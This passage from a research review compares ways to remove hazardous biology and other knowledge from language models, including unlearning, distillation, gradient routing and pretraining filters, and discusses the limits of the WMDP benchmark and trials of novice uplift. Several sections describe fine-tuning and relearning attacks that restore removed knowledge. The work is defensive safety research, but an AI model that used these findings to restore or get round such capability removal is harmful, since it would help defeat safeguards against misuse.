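Newer methods do better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies the same test to models with nearly identical accuracy on the forgotten facts and similar damage to their performance on ordinary text. Adding the paper's technique lowered the accuracy that fine-tuning could recover on both datasets in that comparison. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), forgotten knowledge did not return when researchers trained the edited models further on the retain set, though this is a milder test than fine-tuning on the forgotten subject.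 Neither result shows that the edited model matches a retrained one.

### Edited models compared with exact retraining

Unlearning is rarely compared directly with retraining in language models because retraining them takes so much compute. Financial forecasting models can be retrained in minutes, and Ye (2026), in *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?*, trained 3,200 pairs of them, with one model in each pair trained on all the data and the other without a chosen period. The models rank about 480 large US companies by how much their share prices will fluctuate over the next five days. Ye measured skill as the rank correlation between the predicted and actual orders.

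The year 2020, when the pandemic hit the markets, affected every type of model most. Yet one model retrained without 2020 still predicted that year with a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.55 for the model trained on it. About 93% of the original skill therefore came from patterns the model could learn from other years. One unlearning method tries to turn predictions for the deleted period into noise. As Ye made it more aggressive, skill on 2020 fell towards zero, far below the retrained model's 0.51, and skill on the later test year fell from 0.49 to 0.42.

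To measure how close an edit comes to retraining, Ye calculates its *closure*:

closure = (edited loss − original loss) / (retrained loss − original loss)

All three losses are measured on the deleted data. A closure of 0 means the edit left the loss unchanged, and 1 means the loss matches that of the retrained model. For example, if the loss is 0.4 for the original model, 0.8 for the retrained model and 1.0 for the edited model, the closure is (1.0 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.4) = 1.5, so the edit removed too much, raising the loss 50% more than retraining did.

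Ye tested four methods on the three types of model that forecast well, over four training periods. Of the twelve combinations of method and model type, only one stayed close to 1 in all four periods. It used a method that raises the loss on the deleted data to a fixed threshold. The same method with the same settings did worse on the other two model types.

| Type of model | Closure over the four periods |
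|---|---|
| TSMixer | 0.74 to 1.18 |
| Transformer | 1.12 to 1.36 |
| SegRNN | 0.44 to 0.79 |

The good result for TSMixer was partly luck, because the threshold happened to be near the retrained model's loss, which a developer could not have known without retraining. Ye concludes that anyone relying on such an edit should check it against a retrained model of the same type and period. This is possible for a small forecaster, but for a large language model the purpose of the edit is to avoid retraining.

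Ye also found that a successful deletion can be hard to detect. For 17 of 100 combinations of model, period and deleted year, the average losses of models trained with and without the year differed by less than two standard deviations across seeds. In most of these cases, the models had hardly memorised the deleted year. If an auditor finds no difference between an edited model and its original, the edit may have failed, or there may have been little to remove.

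### Too much forgetting and too little

Language models can show the same errors. The strongly filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 35.4% on the 868 harder WMDP questions, about 10 points above chance. If a developer edited the unfiltered model, which scored 43.0%, until it scored 25% (chance), the drop would suggest that the data had added 18 points. The model retrained without the data scored only 7.6 points lower, so the edit would also have removed about 10 points that the filtered model kept.

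The opposite error occurs when unlearning hides knowledge that remains in the weights. Rathi and Radford's RMU model had both problems. Its loss on medical text started much higher than that of models trained on data filtered to remove medical documents, then dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began. The initial loss overstates what filtering would have achieved, and the rapid drop understates how long the effect of filtering would last. Averaging the two would not help because they measure different things.

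Looking inside a model can help detect knowledge that its outputs don't reveal. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes edited models that seem from their outputs to have forgotten the forget set, although information about it can still be recovered from their internal activity. The paper also explains that edited models have to be compared with retrained ones, because comparing them with the original shows how much the edit changed, not whether it made the change that retraining would have made.

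### Unlearning a dataset to measure its influence

Some uses of unlearning don't require the result to match a retrained model closely. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) presents UnTrac, a method for finding which of several training datasets contributes most to a behaviour. UnTrac applies gradient ascent to one dataset at a time and measures how much the loss on a test set rises. If unlearning overshoots by a similar amount for every dataset, the ranking of the datasets can still be correct.

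UnTrac is closely related to influence functions. A single step of plain gradient ascent gives the same estimate as Grad-Dot, apart from a constant, and a step that takes the curvature of the loss into account gives the classical influence formula. UnTrac takes many steps and recomputes the gradient each time, so it doesn't assume the gradient stays the same. It did poorly with only one step, which may partly explain why the other methods are weak.

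Isonuma and Titov tested UnTrac by pretraining a 125-million-parameter model on eight datasets, including Wikipedia and a collection of books, then retraining it without each dataset in turn for the same number of steps. When the datasets were equal in size, the correlation between UnTrac's estimates and the true effects was 0.42 for toxic text, 0.74 for gender bias and 0.31 for false answers. The best of the older methods reached 0.21, 0.56 and 0.59, so UnTrac did better on toxic text and gender bias but worse on false answers.

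A second version, UnTrac-Inv, unlearns the test set and measures how much the loss rises on each training dataset. It needs one run however many datasets there are, and its correlations were 0.37, 0.81 and 0.58.

These results depend on the settings. With plain gradient ascent instead of the Adam optimiser, UnTrac's correlation for toxic text fell from 0.42 to −0.15. The researchers also chose their settings using the toxic-text test, so the 0.42 may be somewhat too high. The correlations are also uncertain because they are based on only eight datasets. A developer could use UnTrac to decide which dataset to leave out of a retraining experiment, but it doesn't predict how far a WMDP score would fall.

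### Editing a model to match a prediction

Georgiev and colleagues address the problem of missing targets. They first assumed the targets were available, and fine-tuned image classifiers to match the outputs of models retrained without the forget set. This took less than 5% of the compute of full retraining, and training on 4% of the remaining images was enough to guide the model on the rest. Training from scratch needed more than 60% of the full compute to do as well on the forget set.

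In practice nobody has the retrained model's outputs, so their method, datamodel matching, predicts them:

target output for x = current output for x − Σ βᵢ(x)

The sum covers the forget set, and βᵢ(x) is a datamodel's estimate of how much training example i contributes to the output for x. The researchers then fine-tune the model towards these targets. This worked nearly as well as using the true outputs and better than all the earlier gradient-based methods, some of which did worse overall than leaving the model alone.

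Estimating βᵢ(x) required retraining small classifiers between 1,000 and 40,000 times. Georgiev and colleagues exclude this compute from the 5% figure because one set of estimates can serve many deletion requests. TRAK produced estimates with a thousandth of the compute, but models edited using those estimates matched the retrained models less closely.

The datamodel already predicts what filtering would have done, and editing the model to match that prediction lets a developer run new tests on it. But any mistake in the prediction carries over to the edited model. If ten documents state the same fact and the datamodel assigns each of them almost no influence, the target hardly changes and the edited model keeps the fact. Datamodel matching is also unlikely to remove knowledge from the weights, since Lee, Foote and colleagues found that matching even the true outputs left Korean easy to relearn.

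### Distilling the edited model into a fresh one

In that experiment, the model that started from random parameters did not have this problem, which suggested a way to make unlearning last. Lee, Foote and colleagues first edit the model with an ordinary unlearning method, then train a new model from random parameters to reproduce the edited model's outputs on unlabelled text, a process called distillation. The new model learns to behave like the edited one, but training does not push it to acquire knowledge that never shows in those outputs.

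For both Korean and arithmetic, the new models relearned far more slowly than the edited ones, in some cases nearly as slowly as models trained on perfectly filtered data. The quality of the first edit affected how well the new model resisted relearning. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the edited model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the forgotten operations. A method that pushes the model towards equal probabilities for all possible next tokens left it with 80% and 1.3%, and the model distilled from it resisted relearning better.

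Training a new model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried damaging the edited model instead of replacing it. They call this method UNDO. It mixes the edited parameters θ with random noise N:

new parameters = (1 − α) θ + α β N

Distillation then repairs the damage. Setting α = 0 leaves the parameters unchanged, and setting α = β = 1 restarts the model from scratch. More damage made the unlearned material slower to relearn but took more compute to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

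The researchers also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an existing 2-billion-parameter model, to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP measures. They used mild damage (α = 0.25) and text amounting to 0.015% of the original corpus. The model relearned the knowledge more slowly than one given only ordinary unlearning, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88 points on average. The researchers suspect that more distillation would have reduced this loss.

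Distillation fixes only one of the two errors. The new model learns its answers from the edited model, so if the edit suppressed things that a filtered model would have worked out from ordinary text, the new model learns to get them wrong too. It may predict how quickly a filtered model would relearn a subject better than it predicts what that model would know before any fine-tuning. When the aim is to estimate the effect of filtering, saving 20 to 40% of the compute needed to train the filtered model is a small gain, unless the developer cannot practically label the whole corpus.

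## Training one model with removable parts

Gradient routing keeps knowledge of a chosen subject in a separate part of the network from the start of training, whereas unlearning and distillation begin with a model that has already learned the subject. Text on the subject updates only that part, which the developer can delete after training. The remaining network should resemble a model trained with that text filtered out, so a single training run could produce both the model with the knowledge and the counterfactual model without it.

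*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. Ordinary training uses gradients to adjust every parameter. Gradient routing sets some of these gradients to zero, depending on the input, so the corresponding parameters don't change. In an early test, the researchers trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of forests and trees, the subject of 20% of the stories. When every forest story was labelled, filtering made this knowledge hardest to restore through later fine-tuning. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at the other stories.

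### Selective gradient masking

Selective gradient masking, the version Shilov and colleagues developed, damages other knowledge less. It reserves a small part of every layer for the subject. In their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model, that part was one of each layer's 32 attention heads, which move information between words, and 64 of its 4,096 neurons, which process each word separately. How the model learns from a text depends on the text's label.

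| Text | Forward pass (predicting the text) | Backward pass (computing the updates) | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject | The whole network is active | Gradients outside the reserved part become zero | Only the reserved part |
| Labelled as harmless | The reserved part is switched off | Ordinary | Everything except the reserved part |
| Unlabelled | The whole network is active | Ordinary | The whole network |

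When the model trains on text labelled as the subject, it can use all its general knowledge, so the reserved part has to learn only what is specific to the subject. Training on text labelled harmless helps the rest of the network learn to work without the reserved part, which limits the damage from deleting it. Unlabelled text gets no special treatment. In the Wikipedia experiment, the researchers labelled all the biology articles as the subject and a random 10% of the other articles as harmless, and left the rest unlabelled. After training, they deleted the reserved part by setting its parameters to zero.

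The table compares the result with the two filtered models from the same study. It gives the share of an ordinary model's training compute that would be enough to reach the same loss.

| Test articles | Narrow filter | Broad filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 93% | 33% | 62% |
| Other subjects | 110% | 115% | 95% |

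The narrow filter is the fairest comparison because it removed the same articles that the masking method labelled as biology. A developer using the masked model to predict that filter's effect would have predicted a 100-fold compute slowdown on biology, but the actual slowdown was about 20-fold. The developer would also have greatly overestimated the loss of medicine and chemistry. One likely reason is that the reserved part learned some of these subjects from unlabelled articles, and deleting it removed that knowledge too.

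The masked model relearned biology about as slowly as the filtered models. It needed 92 million biology tokens to match the unfiltered model, as many as the broad-filter model and slightly more than the narrow-filter one. Shilov and colleagues also compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that all the models were equally good at general subjects. In this comparison, the masked model relearned faster than the narrow-filter model at first, before the two converged, so deletion had apparently removed some of the biology only superficially.

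The model before deletion is also a poor stand-in for an ordinary model, because biology text could update only a tiny part of the network. It was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, so comparing it before and after deletion would understate how much the biology articles contribute to normal training. When the researchers reserved more neurons and let biology text update some of the shared parameters, the model before deletion was as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 70% of the compute. After deletion, the figure was 12%.

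### Auxiliary modules and the test on children's stories

Roland and colleagues call their method gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). For each subject, it adds a group of new neurons (a module) to every layer, rather than reserving existing neurons. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module and the main network (the core) make the prediction together, and the module always learns from the text. On general text, the core learns, and a randomly chosen module sometimes takes part so that the core can work with or without modules.

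Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies its method when it describes the general parameters as frozen while the model learns from virology. In the experiments, those parameters were also trained on about 30% of the batches of text on the special subjects in the smallest test, and on about half in the main test on real text.

The first test used two million children's stories on 48 topics. The researchers trained a 26-million-parameter model in which four of the topics had their own modules. For comparison, they also trained five models on filtered data, one with all four topics removed and four that each kept only one of them. Scores are again shares of an ordinary model's training, so a model that scores 1 matches the ordinary model.

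| Stories | GRAM | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| The 44 general topics | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Retained topics | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Removed topics | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Removed topics, after fine-tuning on them | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Before rounding, the scores on removed topics were 0.766 with GRAM and 0.780 with filtering. GRAM's estimate of the effect of removal was therefore 0.234, compared with 0.220 from filtering. This error of about 6% is within the variation between seeds. The error on a single topic can be larger. In one configuration, stories about a deadline scored 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering.

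The researchers also gave the models the start of a story in which a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his home. The ordinary model continued with a spaceship and an alien. Both the model that never saw alien stories and the GRAM model without its alien module wrote about robots instead. This is only one sample from each model, but it shows the kind of similarity the scores measure.

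The close match depends partly on the settings. As the researchers raised the share of special-topic batches that could update the core from zero to 100%, the score on removed topics rose from 0.69 to 0.89. The filtered models' score of 0.78 is in the middle of that range, and a developer who had not trained them would not know which setting reproduces it. Edited models have the same problem when there is no filtered model to tune them against. A setting that works on one corpus may carry over to another, but none of the experiments fixed the settings first and then predicted the score of a new filtered model.

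### Real text and larger models

For the second test, Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of their four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Each subject had a module a tenth as wide as the core's layers. The general text included scientific papers in the same format as the specialised ones, so that a gap in loss would reflect the subject rather than the format.

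Deleting modules gave roughly the same scores as filtering the training data, whether the test was on general text, retained subjects or removed subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens of every removed subject. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, whereas a model edited with an unlearning method recovered most of what it had lost.

Four modules allow 16 combinations, so one training run could in principle estimate 16 filtered models. A developer could then check whether removing two subjects together has a larger effect than the separate removals suggest, which influence functions estimate badly. But the researchers compared only five combinations with filtered models, and none of the five kept two or three of the subjects. They found that virology performance was the same with all four modules active as with the virology module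 alone.

The saving in compute also depends on the number of combinations. GRAM took as much compute as one ordinary training run, and training the five filtered models took five times as much. A developer interested in a single filter can train the filtered model with the same compute as GRAM and test it directly. GRAM is more useful when there are several subjects, or when the developer would release the modular model anyway and so needs almost no extra compute to get the estimates.

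The third test added GRAM to the comparison of filtered and ordinary models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At every size, GRAM's score on the removed subjects was close to the filtered model's, so it reproduced the increase in filtering's effect with model size. The test covered only one filter, which kept virology and removed the other three subjects.

At 5 billion parameters, GRAM no longer matched filtering on the retained subject because it did unexpectedly well on virology. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in how they combined gradients from small batches. At smaller sizes, they had shown the model extra text on the special subjects to make up for weak learning in the modules. The new procedure fixed that weakness, but they kept the extra text. In a single-seed check at 200 million parameters, the same change raised the retained score from 0.75 to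 1.11 but moved the removed score only from 0.70 to 0.69. The change therefore seems to affect the estimate of what a model with the data would know more than the estimate of what filtering removes.

### Why unlabelled text collects in the removable part

Both methods let unlabelled text update the whole network, so one might expect hazardous text without a label to teach the core as much as it would in ordinary training. Much less of it ends up there. Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption* and suggest that it happens in three steps:

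1. Labelled text builds features in the designated part that are useful for the whole subject.
2. These features also become active when the model reads unlabelled text on the subject, and improve its predictions.
3. The remaining errors are smaller, so the rest of the network has less to learn from that text.

In *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, Nardo (2025) similarly argues, though informally, that if the model can already get the information from the designated part, training puts no pressure on it to store a second copy elsewhere.

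Several experiments support this explanation. Cloud and colleagues trained a 700-million-parameter model in which only 20 terms, such as "virus" and "PCR", had special routing. They deleted the designated part, repaired the general damage with a little ordinary training, and then fine-tuned the model on two examples from a collection of text on biological threats. Its loss on such text was still 0.182 higher than before deletion, compared with 0.032 on ordinary web text. Excluding the 20 terms from the calculation lowered the increase on biological-threat text only to 0.171, so the designated part had learned much more than those words. The effect did not appear in an older design in which only one module per layer is active at a time. This fits the second step, which requires the designated part to be active when the model processes unlabelled text.

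Shilov and colleagues measured how much the rest of the network still learns from unlabelled text. In their experiment with English and Spanish stories, they left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable part, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same stories, the model would have had all 144 million tokens to learn from. The percentage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are very small.

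They also looked at the gradients directly. Even without masking, Spanish stories changed the reserved part much more than they changed the rest of the network, relative to the size of the parameters. But the rest of the network received updates of similar size from both languages, so size can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters too.

### When the method removes more than a filter would

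Absorption makes gradient routing a better safeguard than filtering when labels are incomplete, but a worse way to predict what filtering would do. In Roland and colleagues' experiment with labels on only half of the text, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and the filtered model scored 0.85. The ordinary model's score was 1, so filtering lowered the score by 0.15 and GRAM lowered it by 0.40. A developer who used GRAM to estimate this filter's effect would overstate it by a factor of about 2.7.

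In the notation used earlier, the real filter gives A(D∖S), where S contains only the labelled text. GRAM's result is probably closer to A(D∖S_full), the model trained without any text on the subject. Similarly, in the Spanish experiment, with 1% of the Spanish stories unlabelled, the masked model's loss on Spanish was almost the same as that of a model trained with a perfect filter. Gradient routing might therefore help estimate what ideal filtering could achieve, but a claim about a released model depends on the filter its developer used.

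For that purpose, a simpler method from the same study may work better. Roland and colleagues first trained a core model on filtered text, then froze it and used LoRA to train a separate set of added parameters on each special subject. Without the added parameters, the core is a filtered model with somewhat less training. It scored 0.85 in the test with missing labels, the same as the filtered model. But performance drops when several sets of added parameters are active together.

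Both studies chose at random which text to leave unlabelled, so every kind of text on the subject also appeared with a label. A real classifier might miss nearly all forum posts on a subject while catching nearly all papers. The designated part might then have few features that help with forum posts, and the core would learn from those posts. Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind as an open question. Until someone tests them, it is hard to know whether a model with the designated part deleted is closer to a model trained on data from a real filter or from an ideal one.

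### No estimate for a model that already exists

Nearly all the evidence on how well these methods match filtering comes from measuring loss. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for the WMDP benchmark to give meaningful results, and the largest GRAM model has 5 billion parameters. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. Nobody yet knows whether fine-tuning a modular model to follow instructions would preserve the separation, so a developer can't assume that knowledge of the subject is still confined to the module in the finished product.

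The developer must also choose the subjects before training begins. If testers find an unexpected ability in a finished model, the developer has no module to delete and would have to train again to add one.

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move knowledge into a removable part of a model that had already been trained. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each word. They added eight experts to every layer and trained these on hazardous text while training the original experts on general text. They then deleted the added experts. In one version of Qwen3.5, the deletion lowered the WMDP biology score from 80.8% to 32.4%. After further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, the score was 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for a model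 edited with RMU.

That is a strong result for removal, but it doesn't show what filtering would have done. Jin and colleagues had no filtered version of these models to compare with, and they applied RMU, an unlearning method, after the deletion. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and RMU then lowered it to 29.6%. About 70% of the drop therefore came from RMU, which can push a model's score below what a filtered model would get.

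Other attempts on finished models have done worse. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested existing unlearning methods, and methods for locating a capability in a network, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. No method achieved all three goals of removing the chosen ability, withstanding attempts to restore it and leaving neighbouring skills intact. The four methods for locating knowledge either did no better than untargeted edits or gave inconclusive results when compared with edits at random places. If researchers can't reliably find where a finished model stores its knowledge of a subject, they can't delete that part to see what the model would have been like without it.

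## Whether lower test scores mean a lost dangerous capability

Experiments on filtering mostly measure loss or WMDP scores, but the safety claim is about what somebody could do with the model. Several different abilities are involved:

- predicting text on the subject, which the loss measures
- answering questions about it
- carrying out a task that depends on it, such as designing an experiment or finding out why one failed
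- giving a person who wants to cause harm more help than a search engine would

A model can have one ability and lack a related one. It might predict the wording of virology papers well but know few of the facts in them, or write a sound protocol that a beginner can't follow.

WMDP tests whether a model can answer questions. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) uses it to measure recall of hazardous knowledge, and tests procedures separately with open-ended questions about 11 real laboratory protocols. In one common version of WMDP, the tester only checks which of four options the model gives the highest probability, so the model doesn't write an answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that differences in chemistry scores don't directly establish differences in the ability to misuse chemistry. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about biology,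 where misuse may also require interpreting images and using tools.

Knowledge can improve without any change in practical skill. Amazon reported that Nova Premier had better theoretical knowledge of cybersecurity but was no more likely to succeed at attacks in hacking exercises.

### Questions that give away their answers

WMDP is flawed even as a test of knowledge, because models can often pick the right answer without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues had to work around this. Three language models shown only the answer options picked the right one 50% to 55% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, at least for the best of the three, Llama 3.3 70B, because its reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

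The three models also tended to succeed on the same questions. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on about

0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501 × 1,273 ≈ 179 questions

In fact they were all right on 405, the questions that the researchers set aside. Some options evidently look correct to any capable model.

The remaining 868 questions still contain some clues. Llama 3.3 got about 696 questions right from the options alone, which leaves

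(696 − 405) / 868 ≈ 34%

The strong-filter model scored about 35% on the same 868 questions when it could read the question as well as the options. Its 10 points above chance may therefore come mostly from spotting likely options, and little from knowledge of the subject. However, Llama 3.3 is ten times larger and knows more biology, which may help it recognise a plausible option. Testing the filtered model on the options alone would help show how much of its score comes from spotting likely options.

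Two other results in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that multiple-choice scores can rise without any new knowledge. In one experiment, the researchers had a language model rewrite the threat-related papers with false information, then added these versions to the training data. They expected this to make the filtered models even worse at WMDP, but it often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit clues in the options. In another experiment, they altered the filtered models' internal activity during the test. This was surprisingly effective at raising scores on the multiple-choice questions, but not when the models couldn't see the options together.

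That second format, the fill-in version of the test, scores each answer on its own. It leaves out 197 questions that make no sense without the list of options, such as those with the option "Both A and C". Every model scores much lower on it, as this comparison with other open models shows.

| Model | All 1,273 questions, multiple choice | 1,076 questions, fill-in |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* | 52.8% | 36.3% |
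| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 36.2% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 46.3% |

Gemma-3 4B beats the unfiltered model by 8 points on one version of the test and ties with it on the other. After correcting for guessing, Llama 3.1 8B seems to know 63% of the answers on the multiple-choice test but only 28% on the fill-in test. The fill-in score is probably lower partly because a model loses points when it knows the answer but would phrase it differently. So the multiple-choice test probably overstates what a model knows, and the fill-in test probably understates it. The strong-filter model's score of 24.4% on the fill-in test is good evidence that it lost knowledge, but weaker evidence that it has none left.

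Asking for written answers avoids both problems. When Rathi and Radford tested their medical models on common health questions, token-level filtering reduced the number of correct answers and also made relevant or coherent replies 3 to 4 times rarer. Replies to ordinary, non-medical requests did not get much worse.

Some replies were nonsense, such as one that called bone cysts a type of bacteria, and others were fluent but false. These replies are better evidence of a lost capability than a near-chance score on a multiple-choice exam, because the model had to produce the information itself. But most of the questions were the kind patients type into a search engine. They can be answered with a few facts, whereas a laboratory project requires many decisions over several weeks.

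### What a score at chance can rule out

Suppose that a filtered model scores exactly 25% on the biology part of WMDP. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* and Amazon's report both give the number of questions as 1,273, so the standard error of the score is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,273) ≈ 0.012

The one-sided 95% upper limit is 1.645 standard errors higher:

0.25 + 1.645 × 0.012 ≈ 0.27

If the model either knows an answer or guesses among four options, a true accuracy of 27% means that it knows

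(0.27 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 2.7%

of the answers, or about 34 of the 1,273. A developer could then reasonably say that the model knows fewer than 3% of the answers. But the strong-filter model scored 39.9% on the full multiple-choice test, so this limit doesn't apply to it there. It reached chance only on the fill-in version.

The calculation depends on how a model guesses when it hasn't learned the answer. On the fill-in version, a model might tend to pick answers written in a common style, and these might usually be wrong. If a model that had learned none of the answers would score 20%, then a model that scores 25% has learned about 6% of them, and the upper limit rises to about 9%.

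Partial knowledge also escapes the limit. A model that can rule out one wrong option has a one in three chance of guessing right, only 8.3 points better than one in four. It could rule out one option on nearly a quarter of the questions and still have an average accuracy below 27%:

0.02 / 0.083 ≈ 24%

A model's knowledge can also be concentrated in one topic, which the average would not show. If WMDP's six biology topics were equally large, each would have about 212 questions, and a model that knew 34 answers, all on one topic, would know 16% of that topic.

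Even a perfect calculation would cover only questions like the ones on the test. The WMDP questions are not a random sample of what an attacker needs to know, so scores on them don't support conclusions about all of that knowledge. A model could fail every question and still know some of the sensitive information that the test's developers left out, although a filter that removes the tested knowledge would probably remove much of that information too.

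Asking ten times as many questions would lower the upper limit from 27% to 25.6%, but the limit would still measure only the ability to answer short questions. It would not show whether the model can find the mistake in a failed experiment, because that depends on general reasoning as well as facts, and the filter leaves most general reasoning intact.

Newer tests measure such tasks more directly. *ABC-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which models write instructions for a laboratory robot, and its developers also tried the task on a real robot. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone, using harmless organisms.

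The models in the published experiments are probably too weak to do well on any of these tests, whether they were trained with or without the removed data. The closest evidence is Marosi and Antal's study of the programming language Rust, in which filtering weakened a practical skill without removing it.

### Whether a model's knowledge helps people in the laboratory

Researchers can measure how much a model helps in practice by comparing people who have access to it with people who have only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, which took place in mid-2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to one of these two groups. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone with harmless materials on tasks that together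 resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The group with AI could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.059). They also got further overall, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

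This is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

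Computer-based tasks gave a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

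Neither study compared models with high and low WMDP scores, so neither can show directly whether help increases with the score. But both gave participants many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. These models helped a great deal at a desk and little, if at all, in a laboratory, though a model's WMDP score is the same in both settings. The score alone therefore can't predict how much a model helps.

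Medicine has a similar gap. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), models working alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of the test cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Standard tests of medical knowledge didn't predict how poorly people would do with the models' help.

One explanation for the weak laboratory results is that novices lack *tacit knowledge*, the skills and judgement that are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique should look like. Another explanation is that participants used the models badly. About 40% of those with AI access never uploaded an image, although people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

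Bad advice was also part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread participants' conversations and notebooks from one task that begins with choosing the right DNA pieces. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, because the right pieces were among those they requested. But only 29 went on to use the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as

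12 / 29 ≈ 41%

instead of 12 / 56, or 21%. The researchers found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. This makes lack of hands-on skill a less reassuring barrier than the trial first suggested. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that people can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks, and that the simplest kinds of misuse require no more than those.

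The best open models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* already scored about 86% on WMDP's biology questions, which leaves little room for this kind of progress to raise the score. Choosing the right DNA pieces also depends on analysing the sequences the model is given, which is closer to a computing skill than to recalling a fact.

A *low* score may still be informative. A model with almost no knowledge of viruses will probably give bad advice about them, and a novice may not notice the errors. But participants got help mostly with general methods such as growing cells, and a filter aimed at weapons might leave much of the text about those methods in the corpus. The strongest filter in *Deep Ignorance* probably removed some of it, because its keyword list includes a common liquid for growing cells. Nobody has tested whether the model trained with that filter gives worse advice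 about cell culture.

How much a filtered model can help may also depend on who is using it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. People with this training could also fill in some facts that a filtered model lacks.

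The most direct experiment would randomly assign people to a filtered or an unfiltered version of the same model. It would need to be large. Suppose that 6.6% of people complete the work with the unfiltered model and that filtering halves this to 3.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

7.85 × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.033 × 0.967) / 0.033² ≈ 670 people

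or nearly nine times as many as in Active Site's trial. Easier tasks would reduce the number needed. The models would also have to be strong enough for the unfiltered version to help in the first place, which the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* probably are not.

### Fine-tuning on the missing subject

Even if filtering removes an ability, someone may be able to restore it. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on scientific papers related to biological threats for 10,000 steps, using about 305 million tokens. According to their survey of earlier work, several hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo other safeguards. The filtered models still resisted the fine-tuning, and they did better than models protected by circuit breaking, an unlearning method, in all but one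 of the tampering tests.

The test was demanding in one respect, because the collection of papers includes some that the question writers had used as sources. The filtered models trained on these papers and still didn't fully catch up. One likely reason is that the fine-tuning made only about two passes through the collection, whereas an unfiltered model's large training corpus repeats many facts in different words.

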